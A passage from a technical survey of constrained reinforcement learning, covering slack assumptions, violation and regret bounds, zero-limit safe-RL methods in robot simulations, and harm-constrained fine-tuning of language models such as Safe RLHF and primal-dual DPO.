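| Strongly convex | arbitrary | log T | √T log T, positive |

A strongly convex loss curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which makes its minimum easier to find. When costs are arbitrary, the benchmark must meet the limit in every round. According to the paper, an earlier method by Hao Yu and colleagues (2017) for costs drawn from a fixed distribution had a violation bound of √T divided by the margin.

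The algorithm doesn't need T in advance, and versions of the first two results hold with high probability as well as on average. But with costs from a fixed distribution, the guarantee covers only net violation, so it is weaker than the one for WC-OPS. The learner also sees each round's whole cost function, while a learner in a CMDP usually sees only the costs along its own path and has to estimate the transitions. The paper reports no experiments.

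### What a total of √T permits

A √T guarantee is least useful for rare, serious harms, where the limit permits few events. Ignoring constants, it allows a robot up to 1,000 collisions above the limit over a million trips. With a limit of 0.10 collisions per trip, which permits 100,000 collisions, that is an increase of 1%. With a limit of one collision in 10,000 trips, which permits 100, the excess is ten times the number permitted.

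Most of the violation may also come early. If the total grows like √t, half of it occurs in the first quarter of the run. The bound doesn't limit any single episode, so a thousand episodes that each exceed the limit by one unit would satisfy it. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) includes a warning that its cumulative guarantees don't imply safety in each episode. To guarantee that, Zuo and Stradi assume that the learner knows a strictly feasible policy.

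With slack, total violation can stay below a constant, as it does for CV-OPS. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) credits Yu and Neely (2016) with an earlier result of this kind in online convex optimisation. A constant bound can exceed √T in a short run, but it is smaller than √T once the run is long enough.

### When costs change without warning

WC-OPS can also handle costs that change arbitrarily. It uses plain averages of past costs while total violation stays below a threshold that grows like √T. Above the threshold, it gives recent costs more weight, so the set of permitted policies adjusts to current costs. Net violation grows only like √T, and this bound doesn't depend on ρ. Some policy must still stay within the limits throughout, but it needs no margin.

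The reward guarantee does depend on the margin. WC-OPS is guaranteed to earn only about ρ/(1+ρ) of the best reward available with no limits, minus a regret term of order √T. That share is 50% at ρ = 1 (the largest value on this scale), 9% at ρ = 0.1, and zero at ρ = 0, where the guarantee no longer ensures any reward.

The fraction comes from mixing two policies. Take a policy with slack ρ at every step and any other policy, whose cost per step is at most 1 above the limit. Using the second with probability ρ/(1+ρ) gives an average cost of at most

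−ρ · 1/(1+ρ) + 1 · ρ/(1+ρ) = 0.

This mixture meets the limit whatever the costs are, so WC-OPS never excludes it. The proof compares the learner with the whole mixture, so the safe policy's reward counts too. If the warehouse's cautious route always has zero cost and earns 0.2, while the risky route earns 1, the mixture earns about 0.27 per trip, compared with 0.09 if the cautious route's reward were left out.

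The margin in this result is stricter than the usual one because it is the slack at the worst state and action the safe policy visits. A policy with plenty of slack on nine steps and none on the tenth counts as having no margin. Germano and colleagues measure slack over the whole episode, but they compare reward with the best policy that meets the limits on average, which is an easier benchmark.

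In *No-Regret is not enough!*, Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee more than ρ/(1+ρ) of the benchmark's reward, where ρ is the slack. Part of the reason is unrelated to learning. If one action earns 1 and always exceeds the limit by 1, and the alternative earns nothing and has slack of 0.1, even someone who knew all the costs could take the first action only one time in eleven and stay within the limit on average. The benchmark ignores the limit and can take the first action every time, so about 9% of its reward is the best anyone could do.

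Uncertainty about the future causes a further loss. Suppose the rewarding action earns 1 and exceeds the limit by 1 in the first half of a run, then earns nothing. In the second half, its cost may fall to 1 below the limit, so that taking it throughout the run meets the limit on average, or it may stay 1 above. The safe action always has slack of 0.1.

The learner can't tell the versions apart during the first half, so to be sure of finishing with no net violation, it can take the rewarding action at most 18% of the time. This limit applies even if the first version is the real one, in which case it could have taken the action every time. With no slack, it couldn't take the action at all. The margin offsets violations from a mistake that the learner can't yet recognise. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved that in this kind of problem, no algorithm can always keep both regret and violation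 sublinear against the best policy that meets the limits on average.

One way to avoid that theorem is to compare the learner with the best policy that meets the limits in every episode. Yu and colleagues do this for arbitrary costs, and so do Stradi and colleagues in part of their 2025 paper, where the rates are again √T if their condition on the margin holds and T^(3/4) if it doesn't. The regret guarantee looks better because the new benchmark earns less reward. In the example, it could take the rewarding action only 9% of the time.

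### Whether only the proofs need slack

When costs come from a fixed distribution and the operator can accept violation of order √T, slack is mostly a convenience for writing proofs. Efroni and colleagues already had evidence for this in 2020. Their OptCMDP algorithm requires only that some policy meets the limits, and its bounds on regret and positive violation grow like √T and do not depend on ρ. The violation bounds for their price-based algorithms contain the factor 1 + 1/ρ on the same class of problems, so the factor comes from the method or its analysis rather than from the problem.

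A finite multiplier can exist without slack, as in the earlier example of the two-route robot with no margin. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a theorem that gives the same result for a broad class of finite problems with long-run average rewards. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) assumes strong duality directly, which allows for problems where every permitted policy lies exactly on the limit.

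The objection fails when the operator wants less violation than √T, since every method that achieves this has regret of at least about √T/ρ on some problems. It also fails when costs change arbitrarily, because the limit of ρ/(1+ρ) applies to every algorithm with sublinear violation.

Computation is another obstacle. OptCMDP and WC-OPS both optimise over a table of every state and action in each episode, which Stradi and colleagues called "highly inefficient" in their 2025 paper. Lagrange multiplier methods avoid this and can train a neural network, but their theorems usually still assume slack, which Saxena and Aggarwal describe as standard in such analyses. Adding a regulariser doesn't always remove the assumption. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds one to the multiplier update and still uses a strictly feasible policy to bound the multiplier. Yu and colleagues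 designed a regulariser that does remove the assumption, but so far only for convex problems without states.

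## Robot simulations in which no violation is allowed

For some harms, tolerating any rate above zero seems wrong, so the obvious limit is zero. In most robot simulations the cost counts harmful events, such as steps in contact with an obstacle, so no policy can have an expected cost below zero. With a limit of zero, the Slater margin ρ is therefore exactly zero if some policy is perfectly safe. Otherwise, no policy meets the limit.

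Methods that rely on slack don't work when the limit is zero. Tightening the limit by a buffer κ would require a policy with a cost of −κ, which is impossible because costs can't be negative. A known safe policy has no margin below the limit, so the learner can never mix in an untested one. Sample bounds for strict safety also become infinite. For learners that explore episode by episode, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a bound of about SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes of H steps to find a policy with no violation, where ρ is the slack.

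Work from late 2026 on stabilising the multiplier has the same gap. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) replace the usual multiplier update with a smoother one. Their bound on violations assumes that a policy with slack exists, and their proof that training finds the best policy assumes a limit above zero. They used limits of 5 and 50 on HASARD, a set of test tasks with first-person camera views.

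If costs are never negative, limiting their average to zero means the cost must be zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this fact to turn "never enter an unsafe state" into a limit on expected cost, which standard algorithms accept.

### A price that only rises

A primal-dual method lowers the multiplier λ only when the cost is below the limit. The cost never goes below a limit of zero, so λ never falls. Wagner and colleagues argue that the starting value of λ then matters a great deal, because a low value permits unsafe behaviour and a high one makes the policy permanently overcautious.

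Suppose the warehouse robot is learning a fast route that earns 1 per trip, but its exploratory movements cause a collision on 1% of trips. A cautious route earns 0.2 and never causes one. If each collision raises the penalty per collision by 0.1, the penalty grows by about 0.001 per trip. After 80,000 trips it reaches 80, and the fast route scores 1 − 80 × 0.01 = 0.2, the same as the cautious route. The robot switches and never goes back, even if a little more practice would have eliminated the collisions. If the limit had allowed collisions on 2% of trips, the penalty would have stayed near zero.

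The multiplier λ sometimes never converges. With a limit of zero, the robot from the first section that chooses its speed has to stand still, but no finite λ stops it completely, so λ grows with every trip. With the same step size, λ is about 42 after a million trips, and the robot still moves at a speed of 0.012.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used primal-dual method, with the limit set to zero. The method caused few violations, but its reward was close to zero.

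### Updates that ignore reward

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, considers only policies close to the current one at each update. This set is called the trust region, and closeness means a small KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ. CPO picks the policy in this region with the highest reward among those that meet the cost limit. If none of them does, it takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as far as the region allows and ignores reward. CPO doesn't carry a penalty weight for violations over from one update to the next.

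With a limit of zero, CPO can stay in recovery for all of training. Wagner and colleagues give an example with two decisions. In the first state, action a leads to a second state, where action a may cause harm and action b is safe. The best policy takes a and then b, earning the full reward at no cost.

A starting policy that tries every action sometimes causes harm. No single update can reduce the probability of the harmful action to exactly zero, because the KL divergence would then be infinite. Every policy in the trust region therefore has some cost, so CPO takes a recovery step at every update. The cost falls fastest when the policy both chooses the harmful action less often and visits the second state less often, so CPO never raises the probability of visiting that state. If the starting policy visits it on 10% of runs, the reward never exceeds 10% of the best possible.

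SB-TRPO, short for safety-biased trust region policy optimisation, requires only a fraction β of the achievable reduction. Let c be the current cost and c* the lowest cost in the trust region. The update maximises reward among the policies in the region whose cost is at most

c − β(c − c*).

At least one policy always qualifies, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery step. Setting β = 1 gives CPO again.

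Suppose the harmful action always causes harm and both probabilities start at 50%, so 25% of runs end in harm. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that the trust region allows a total divergence of 0.015 per run. CPO's first update reduces visits to about 45% and the harmful action to about 40%, which brings harm down to 18%. With β = 0.75, SB-TRPO only has to reduce harm to about 20%. It can do that by cutting the harmful action to 38%, which leaves enough of the trust region to raise visits to 52%.

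### What the convergence theorem covers

Wagner and colleagues prove that, from any starting policy, the cost under this update converges to the lowest achievable value. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best that any lowest-cost policy can earn. The theorem needs no margin and holds even if every policy causes some harm.

In the proof, each update is constructed so that the cost never rises. The cost also cannot level off above the minimum, because mixing in a little of a safer policy would then give a lower-cost policy inside the trust region, and the update would have to achieve a fixed fraction of that improvement. The argument for reward is similar, but mixes in the highest-reward policy among those with the lowest cost. It requires β below 1 so that the mixture meets the cost requirement without leaving the trust region.

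The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and an exact solution to every update, which requires the true reward and cost of every nearby policy. It guarantees only that the cost approaches zero if training continues for long enough, and doesn't establish how quickly. In the two-decision example, the harmful action keeps a positive probability after any finite number of updates, so the policy that a designer installs still has some cost.

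The version for neural networks is an approximation. It calculates the step that most improves reward and the step that most reduces cost, then blends them with just enough of the second to achieve the required reduction. If the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2, β = 0.75 requires three-quarters of that reduction, or 1.5, so the cost step gets a weight of 2.5/3, or 83%. For this version, Wagner and colleagues prove only that a small enough step lowers the cost, and that it doesn't lower the reward unless the cost step works against the reward. Both results assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples.

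### Seven simulated tasks

The experiments used Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In five tasks, all at the highest difficulty level, a simple robot called Point or Car had to circle an area, push a box or reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the other two, a hopping or swimming robot had to respect a speed limit. Wagner and colleagues set β = 0.75 throughout for SB-TRPO and compared it with ten existing algorithms, each with a limit of zero. Every algorithm trained for 20 million steps on each task, with five random seeds.

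They report two measures. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation. Safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table shows SB-TRPO and five of the other algorithms on an easy task, Car Circle, and a hard one, Car Goal.

| Algorithm | Car Circle: safety probability | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Goal: safety probability | Car Goal: safe reward |
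|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.99 | 7.5 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.86 | 7.5 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| FOCOPS | 0.96 | 8.1 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| CPO | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 | −0.73 |
| C-TRPO | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.89 | −1.9 |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and got almost eight times the reward. CPO and C-TRPO, which both have a recovery phase, mostly drove back and forth near the centre instead of circling. Their updates were at best roughly perpendicular to the direction that increases reward, as the two-decision example suggests. The primal-dual methods did better here than the argument about rising penalties implies. TRPO-Lagrangian got the most reward of the six methods, but its safety varied widely between seeds.

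No algorithm was close to perfectly safe on the box-pushing and goal tasks. SB-TRPO broke the limit in about a third of Car Goal episodes. Its average cost there was 18 per episode, so the unsafe episodes averaged roughly 50 units each, far more than a brief touch would add. C-TRPO was the safest on this task, but its negative reward suggests it often moved away from the goal, and a stationary robot would have earned more. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend additional safeguards when a robot is in use.

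The results also depend on how the algorithm estimates the value of actions. The main version averages the outcomes of whole episodes. With the same β, a version that uses a learned value estimate had a safe reward of 5.9 on Car Goal, compared with 1.4 for the main version, but a safety probability of 0.40. Raising β to 0.8 brought the safety probability back up to 0.62 and reduced the safe reward to 2.3. The same β can therefore give different levels of safety in different versions of the algorithm.

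### Raising the limit to 15

Wagner and colleagues also tested four of the existing algorithms with a limit of 15 on four tasks. This table shows how the results changed on Car Circle and Point Goal, another hard task.

| Algorithm | Car Circle: safety probability | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Goal: safety probability | Point Goal: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.44 | 11 → 6.8 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.09 → −0.18 |
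| RCPO | 0.90 → 0.61 | 10 → 9.4 | 0.85 → 0.71 | −0.01 → 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.99 → 0.54 | 0.96 → 8.3 | 0.86 → 0.69 | −1.3 → 0.29 |
| C-TRPO | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 11 | 0.88 → 0.66 | −2.2 → 1.2 |

They conclude that the looser limit made the algorithms much less safe on easy tasks without substantially improving reward, and that on hard tasks it modestly improved reward but clearly reduced safety. Most of the results fit this conclusion. On the swimming task, all four algorithms ended up with almost no safe episodes.

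It doesn't fit CPO and C-TRPO on Car Circle, an easy task. Under a looser limit, their safe rewards rose roughly ninefold and twentyfold, even though this measure gives no credit for unsafe episodes. The looser limit lets these two algorithms leave the recovery phase, so the gain supports Wagner and colleagues' explanation of why they fail when the limit is zero. The gain also means part of SB-TRPO's advantage comes from running its competitors under a limit they handle badly. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 nearly matches SB-TRPO, which has a safety probability of 0.68 and a safe reward of 1.6.

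A single limit of 15 is also a crude test. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires a tolerance of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on the circle and speed tasks. A limit of 15 was therefore far too loose for Car Circle, and they report no run with a limit of 0.5 or 1.

### Whether a positive limit misstates the goal

Wagner and colleagues object on principle to positive limits. They argue that if any violation is catastrophic, no amount is acceptable, and that a designer who sets the limit at 15 has confused the goal with a training setting. The tolerance that learning requires varies between tasks and algorithms, so it isn't a measure of how much harm people are willing to accept. Ganai and colleagues also complain that choosing the limit takes a lot of tuning.

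This is a good argument against limits of 15 or 25 (25 is a common choice in Safety Gymnasium), but it is weaker against a small rate that someone has chosen deliberately. Ganai and colleagues point out that in a random environment even the safest policy may sometimes enter an unsafe state, and then no policy meets a limit of zero. SB-TRPO would aim for the lowest achievable cost instead. Under that goal, however, any reduction in harm, however tiny, outweighs any amount of reward, so a delivery robot would have to stay parked if driving carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision.

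Testing also cannot confirm that a robot's collision rate is zero. If the robot completes 10,000 trips without a collision, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The same result would be enough to show, at that confidence, that the rate is below a limit of 1 in 1,000.

SB-TRPO also requires someone to choose a tolerance, in this case by setting β. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 traded reward for safety almost linearly. β is harder to interpret than a collision rate.

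A small positive limit restores a margin, which equals the limit if a parked robot never causes harm. But at a limit of 0.0001, the factor 1/ρ² in the sample bounds is 100 million, so the guarantee has little practical use. The better reason to state a small rate is that people can debate and test it. A limit of zero makes sense when a known policy rules out the harm completely, for example by keeping the robot behind a fence.

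### Fewer accidents to learn from

As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of what to avoid. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Their algorithms learn a feasibility function, which estimates how close each state is to a violation. The function is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.97, its value is 0.74 for a state ten steps from a violation, 0.05 for a state 100 steps away, and zero for a state that never leads to a violation.

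Suppose a learner estimates this function from K sampled runs. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ.

A second theorem proves that making a policy safer increases σ or leaves it unchanged in states far from a violation. The bound on the error therefore rises. This doesn't prove that the error itself rises, and the bound can be very loose.

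Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a random walk in which a robot starts ten steps from a hazard and moves one step closer or further away each time. If a safer policy reduces its chance of moving closer from 90% to 60%, the average time to a violation increases from 12.5 steps to 50. With 100 sampled runs, the bound on the error rises from about 2% to more than 500%. The actual average error also rises, but only from about 0.6% to 5%, so the danger is much smaller than the bound suggests.

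The theorems also don't cover policies that almost never cause a violation, which are the ones that matter most here. They apply only to states from which a violation is certain to happen eventually, and the second theorem assumes that each step is at least as likely as not to bring the violation closer.

The evidence for such policies comes from experiments. Yang and colleagues train a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the first. The second policy collects half the data whenever more than 95% of recent states appear safe, and the algorithm reweights those data to correct for the difference between the two policies. Yang and colleagues intend this method only for training in a simulator.

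They tested the method on 14 Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of zero, for two million steps each. Violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly every task without the second policy. Adding the second policy raised that share about tenfold on most tasks, and the feasibility estimates were more accurate in the four tasks they examined. The average cost per episode on Point Goal fell from 0.61 to 0.09, with almost the same reward. The navigation tasks were easier versions than those Wagner and colleagues used, so the numbers aren't comparable with theirs.

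The benefit was uneven. On Point Push, the average cost fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but this difference was smaller than the spread between seeds. An algorithm with a simple fixed penalty achieved a lower average cost of 0.38.

This method also uses a tolerance, because a learned feasibility function is almost never exactly zero. The algorithm treats any action with a value of 0.1 or less as safe. At γ = 0.97, that includes an action certain to cause a violation 76 steps later. Across eight tasks, lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced the average cost from 0.3% to less than 0.05% of an unconstrained policy's cost, and the average reward from 94% to 88% of that policy's reward. The higher threshold therefore gained some reward with very little harm, which the test with a limit of 15 couldn't have shown.

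### States from which no action is safe

Sometimes a violation is already unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs at least 40 metres to stop if its maximum braking is 5 metres per second squared. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead and the car can only brake, it will hit the obstacle whatever the policy does.

In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) use a neural network to estimate a separate multiplier for each state. If every policy exceeds the limit from some state, every update raises that state's multiplier, and it grows without bound. They therefore use the multipliers to identify unsafe states. Zero means the limit doesn't affect behaviour in that state, a positive finite value means the state is on the edge of safety, and a very large value means no policy is safe there. In practice, they treat any value above 2 as infinite.

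Ma and colleagues tested the signal with a positive limit, and it is less reliable when the limit is zero. The robot that has to stand still has a perfectly safe policy, yet its multiplier also grows forever. An ever-growing multiplier can therefore mean that no safe policy exists, or only that the safe policy has no slack. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming strong duality, though they expect the signal to work in some cases where the assumption fails.

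A method with a single multiplier also has trouble when some starting states make a violation unavoidable. Even if only one state in a thousand does so, the average violation never reaches zero, and the multiplier keeps rising for every other state as well. Ganai and colleagues therefore use two goals, weighted by the estimated chance that even the safest policy will cause a violation. Where safety is possible, the policy maximises reward without violations, and elsewhere it minimises the total violation. Their proof that training converges to a local optimum assumes "strict feasibility", but this requires only a policy that avoids violations wherever possible, not one with slack.

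*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of goals but measures harm on a scale that can go below zero. For example, if a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, harm could be defined as 0.5 minus the distance. A robot 0.8 metres away would then have a harm of −0.3, which gives it slack of 0.3 under a limit of zero. A cost that only counts violations would be zero at both 0.5 and 0.8 metres. Measuring distance therefore makes room for a buffer, which the method includes as an option. The method limits the worst harm in an episode rather than the total, so that extra distance at one moment can't offset a collision at another. The CMDP theorems that use ρ apply to totals, so they don't apply directly to this method.

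FAITH trains one network to pursue the task and another, called a safety filter, to correct its actions. The filter makes the smallest change that brings predicted harm within the limit. If no action can do that, it chooses one close to the least harmful. In a simulated walking task, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. The robot also learned to give up its balance and fall away from a nearby person when a strong push made it impossible to both stay upright and avoid them. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned filter as a practical estimate of safety, not a formal guarantee.

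## Fine-tuning language models under an average harm limit

A limit of zero leaves no slack in most robot simulations, where costs are never negative. Research on language models often measures harm with a learned model trained to give safe responses negative scores, so average harm can fall below a limit of zero. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, and several later methods added guarantees, most of which assume a margin below the limit. In practice, the measured margin is only as accurate as the learned model.

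### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model toward responses with high predicted reward. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to the version that training started from, called the reference model.

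A single ranking mixes helpfulness with harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, while the harm rankings and safety labels train a separate cost model.

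Comparisons determine only differences in cost, so adding 5 to every cost would leave every comparison unchanged. The labels fix the zero point, because training pushes the cost of responses labeled unsafe above zero and the cost of those labeled safe below it.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over prompts and responses. They trained in three rounds with limits of 0, −3 and −3, collecting new data and fitting new reward and cost models each time.

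Training is a primal-dual loop that updates the language model and a multiplier, λ. Each multiplier update changes the logarithm of λ by αλ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, where α is a step size. The paper states no cap on λ. In the third round, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1, so an average cost that stayed 1 above the limit would raise λ to about 4 in 20 updates and past 100,000 by the 28th. The language model's update is divided by 1 + λ, which keeps its size under control, but at such a large λ helpfulness would have almost no weight, so training under a limit that is impossible to meet would in effect only reduce harm.

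Fine-tuning started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. After three rounds, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo rating scale used in chess. When GPT-4 judged the responses, seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

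These results are strong, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

### Other ways to set the price

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) keeps the loop but drops the separate reward and cost models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the comparisons. DPO uses a formula for the best model under a KL penalty of weight β. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one, so the scores can be recovered from the best model's probabilities.

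At price λ the score is helpfulness minus λ times harm. For two responses to the same prompt, it follows that

harm gap = (helpfulness gap − β × log-ratio gap) / λ,

where the log-ratio is the logarithm of a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. An ordinary DPO model trained for helpfulness supplies the first gap on the right. The method then adjusts a second model until the harm gaps fit the human comparisons, estimates that model's average harm, updates λ and repeats. At the end it picks one of the trained models at random.

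*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged. In its best-tested form, LARA samples 20 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times its harm score. Under this rule, the average harm score never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find a λ that meets the limit. The search used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.

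Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, do without a search. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

reward − λ × max(0, average cost − b)

with a fixed weight λ. Unlike the Lagrangian, this expression gives no credit for unused allowance. CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, whose output lies between 0 and 1.

The last method addresses oscillation like that in the warehouse robot's loop, which matters here because developers deploy the final model from training. In each round, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) predicts the next policy and the next weight on the harm penalty, then updates each using the other's predicted value.

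A simple game shows the benefit of optimistic updates. One player chooses x to maximise xy, the other chooses y to minimise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary updates spiral outward, and after 1,000 rounds they are about 145 times as far from the solution as when they started. Optimistic updates end at less than 1% of their starting distance. Fine-tuning is less unstable than this game because the KL penalty steadies the policy.

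### Which guarantees assume a margin

A finite CMDP has a finite optimal multiplier even without a margin, but a KL penalty removes this guarantee. Suppose the reference model gives two responses to a prompt, each half the time. The harmful answer has reward 1 and cost 1, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −1. With a KL weight of β = 1, the optimal multiplier λ is 0.5 for a limit of 0 (margin 1), 1.6 for a limit of −0.8 (margin 0.2) and 2.8 for a limit of −0.98 (margin 0.02). A limit of −1 leaves no margin and requires the model to refuse every time. No finite λ achieves this, because the optimal policy under the KL penalty still gives the harmful answer some probability.

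Du and colleagues compare the assumptions behind their method with those behind eight others. MoCAN and PeCAN (Huang and colleagues, 2024) compute the multiplier from the reference model's responses and then train once. CAID (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats those two steps. SACPO (Wachi and colleagues, 2024) trains for helpfulness and then for safety, using a multiplier the operator supplies. The table includes part of this comparison, along with the assumptions behind this section's other methods.

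| Method | What it guarantees | Assumes a strictly feasible policy? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | nothing formal | no | – |
| Primal-dual DPO | reward close to the best, small violation | yes | a known bound on the multiplier |
| MoCAN, PeCAN | bounds on the final model's performance | yes | the truly best policy meets the limit under the learned cost model |
| CAID | bounds on the final model's performance | yes | a strongly convex dual function, and a bounded loss from using a neural network |
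| SACPO | bounds that worsen with the error in the multiplier | yes | the best multiplier |
| LARA | a multiplier close to the best one | yes | a search range that contains the best multiplier, and a cost that responds to λ throughout it |
| CS-RLHF | violation of at most ε | no | a large enough penalty weight, and training that finds the exact optimum |
| Optimistic primal-dual | the last model converges | yes | bounded scores, and a reference model that gives every response some probability |

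Du and colleagues' comparison lists only two assumptions for primal-dual DPO, Slater's condition and the standard model of human comparisons. Their formal assumption also requires the operator to know a number at least as large as (R* − r₀)/ρ, the bound on the multiplier from the first section. The algorithm takes this number as an input and caps λ at twice its value. In practice, they tune the cap and set it to 10, which corresponds to a bound of 5. If a cautious model had a slack of 0.2, that bound would be valid only if the best model's KL-penalised reward was at most 1 higher than the cautious model's.

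Neither Safe RLHF nor any of the four successors takes the margin itself as an input, though LARA needs an upper end for its search range. The optimistic method as stated needs neither a margin nor a cap, and its step sizes can be set using only the largest possible score and the number of limits. It provably converges to the best policy when training can choose any distribution over responses. For a neural network, the last model only gets near the best one.

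The extra assumption behind MoCAN and PeCAN is hard to meet when a harm limit reduces the achievable reward. The best policy then has no slack, so the assumption fails if the learned model overstates that policy's harm by any amount. Du and colleagues also call the assumption hard to verify.

CS-RLHF replaces the margin with a permitted violation ε, as the relaxed goal in the simulator does. The weight λ must be at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can range from −R to R, λ must be at least 2R/ε.

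Pandit and colleagues don't use this formula to set the weight. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, the weight of 30 that they tested would guarantee only that the violation is at most 0.33, on a cost scale from 0 to 1. With a margin of 0.5, and ignoring the KL penalty, the true multiplier would be at most 20, so a weight of 30 would rule out any violation at the optimum.

Some of these bounds are far too loose for real language models. LARA's error bound grows exponentially with the top of the search range. If scores lie between −1 and 1, and β and the top of the range are both 1, the theorem requires at least 9.5 million responses per prompt. In primal-dual DPO, a response that appears in none of the harm comparisons has an error term at least as large as the largest possible cost, before constants. Most responses a language model writes are of this kind.

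### Whether a refusing model provides the margin

Du and colleagues defend Slater's condition with the example of a language model that refuses to answer harmful questions. This "do-nothing" policy suits a chatbot better than a car. Annotators label a plain refusal as safe, so a good cost model should give it a negative cost. A model that refuses everything would then be strictly feasible under a limit of 0. Under the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used later, the average cost of its refusals would have to be below −3.

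A learned cost model may not score refusals this way. Pandit and colleagues quote a reply that refuses to help someone get sensitive information from government databases. Safe RLHF's cost model scored it +0.70, which is on the unsafe side. They report that, on 1,000 test examples, this model classified all 534 unsafe responses correctly but also classified 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe, an accuracy of 58%.

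Dai and colleagues report accuracies of 85% to 96% for their three cost models. Different versions of the model or the data may explain the conflict. If the lower figure is right, a model that refuses everything could be harmless and still have no measured margin.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the measured errors to an imbalance between comparisons and labels. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and in their worked example this pushes a safe response to a cost of about +0.1, on the unsafe side. But Dai and colleagues' training formula includes the labels of both responses with every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With that weighting, the response in the example gets a cost of −0.45 and stays on the safe side. The measured errors may be real, but this explanation for them is weak.

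The KL penalty also lowers the score of a model that refuses everything. If the reference model refuses 1% of the time on every prompt, a model that always refuses in the same words has a KL divergence from it of ln 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.1, the value Du and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.46. The bound on the multiplier has to account for this penalty as well as the lost helpfulness.

### Margins in the cost model's units

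A margin of 0.2 on a learned scale has no fixed meaning outside the model that produced it. Dai and colleagues used limits as low as −3, while Du and colleagues settled on +1.495. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for a Llama model and +0.8 for a Qwen model, because the two models had very different average costs before any adjustment. They also describe training their cost models with the standard comparison objective, which alone does not set the zero point.

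Even when zero separates safe responses from harmful ones, an average cost doesn't determine how often a model causes harm. If 90% of responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of +6, the average is −3. This model would meet the stricter limit that Dai and colleagues used, even though one in ten of its answers would be clearly harmful. Very safe responses offset harmful ones, just as safe episodes offset unsafe ones in net violation. A model could therefore offset harmful answers by refusing harmless questions. Methods that limit the cost of each response or the probability of harm avoid this offsetting.

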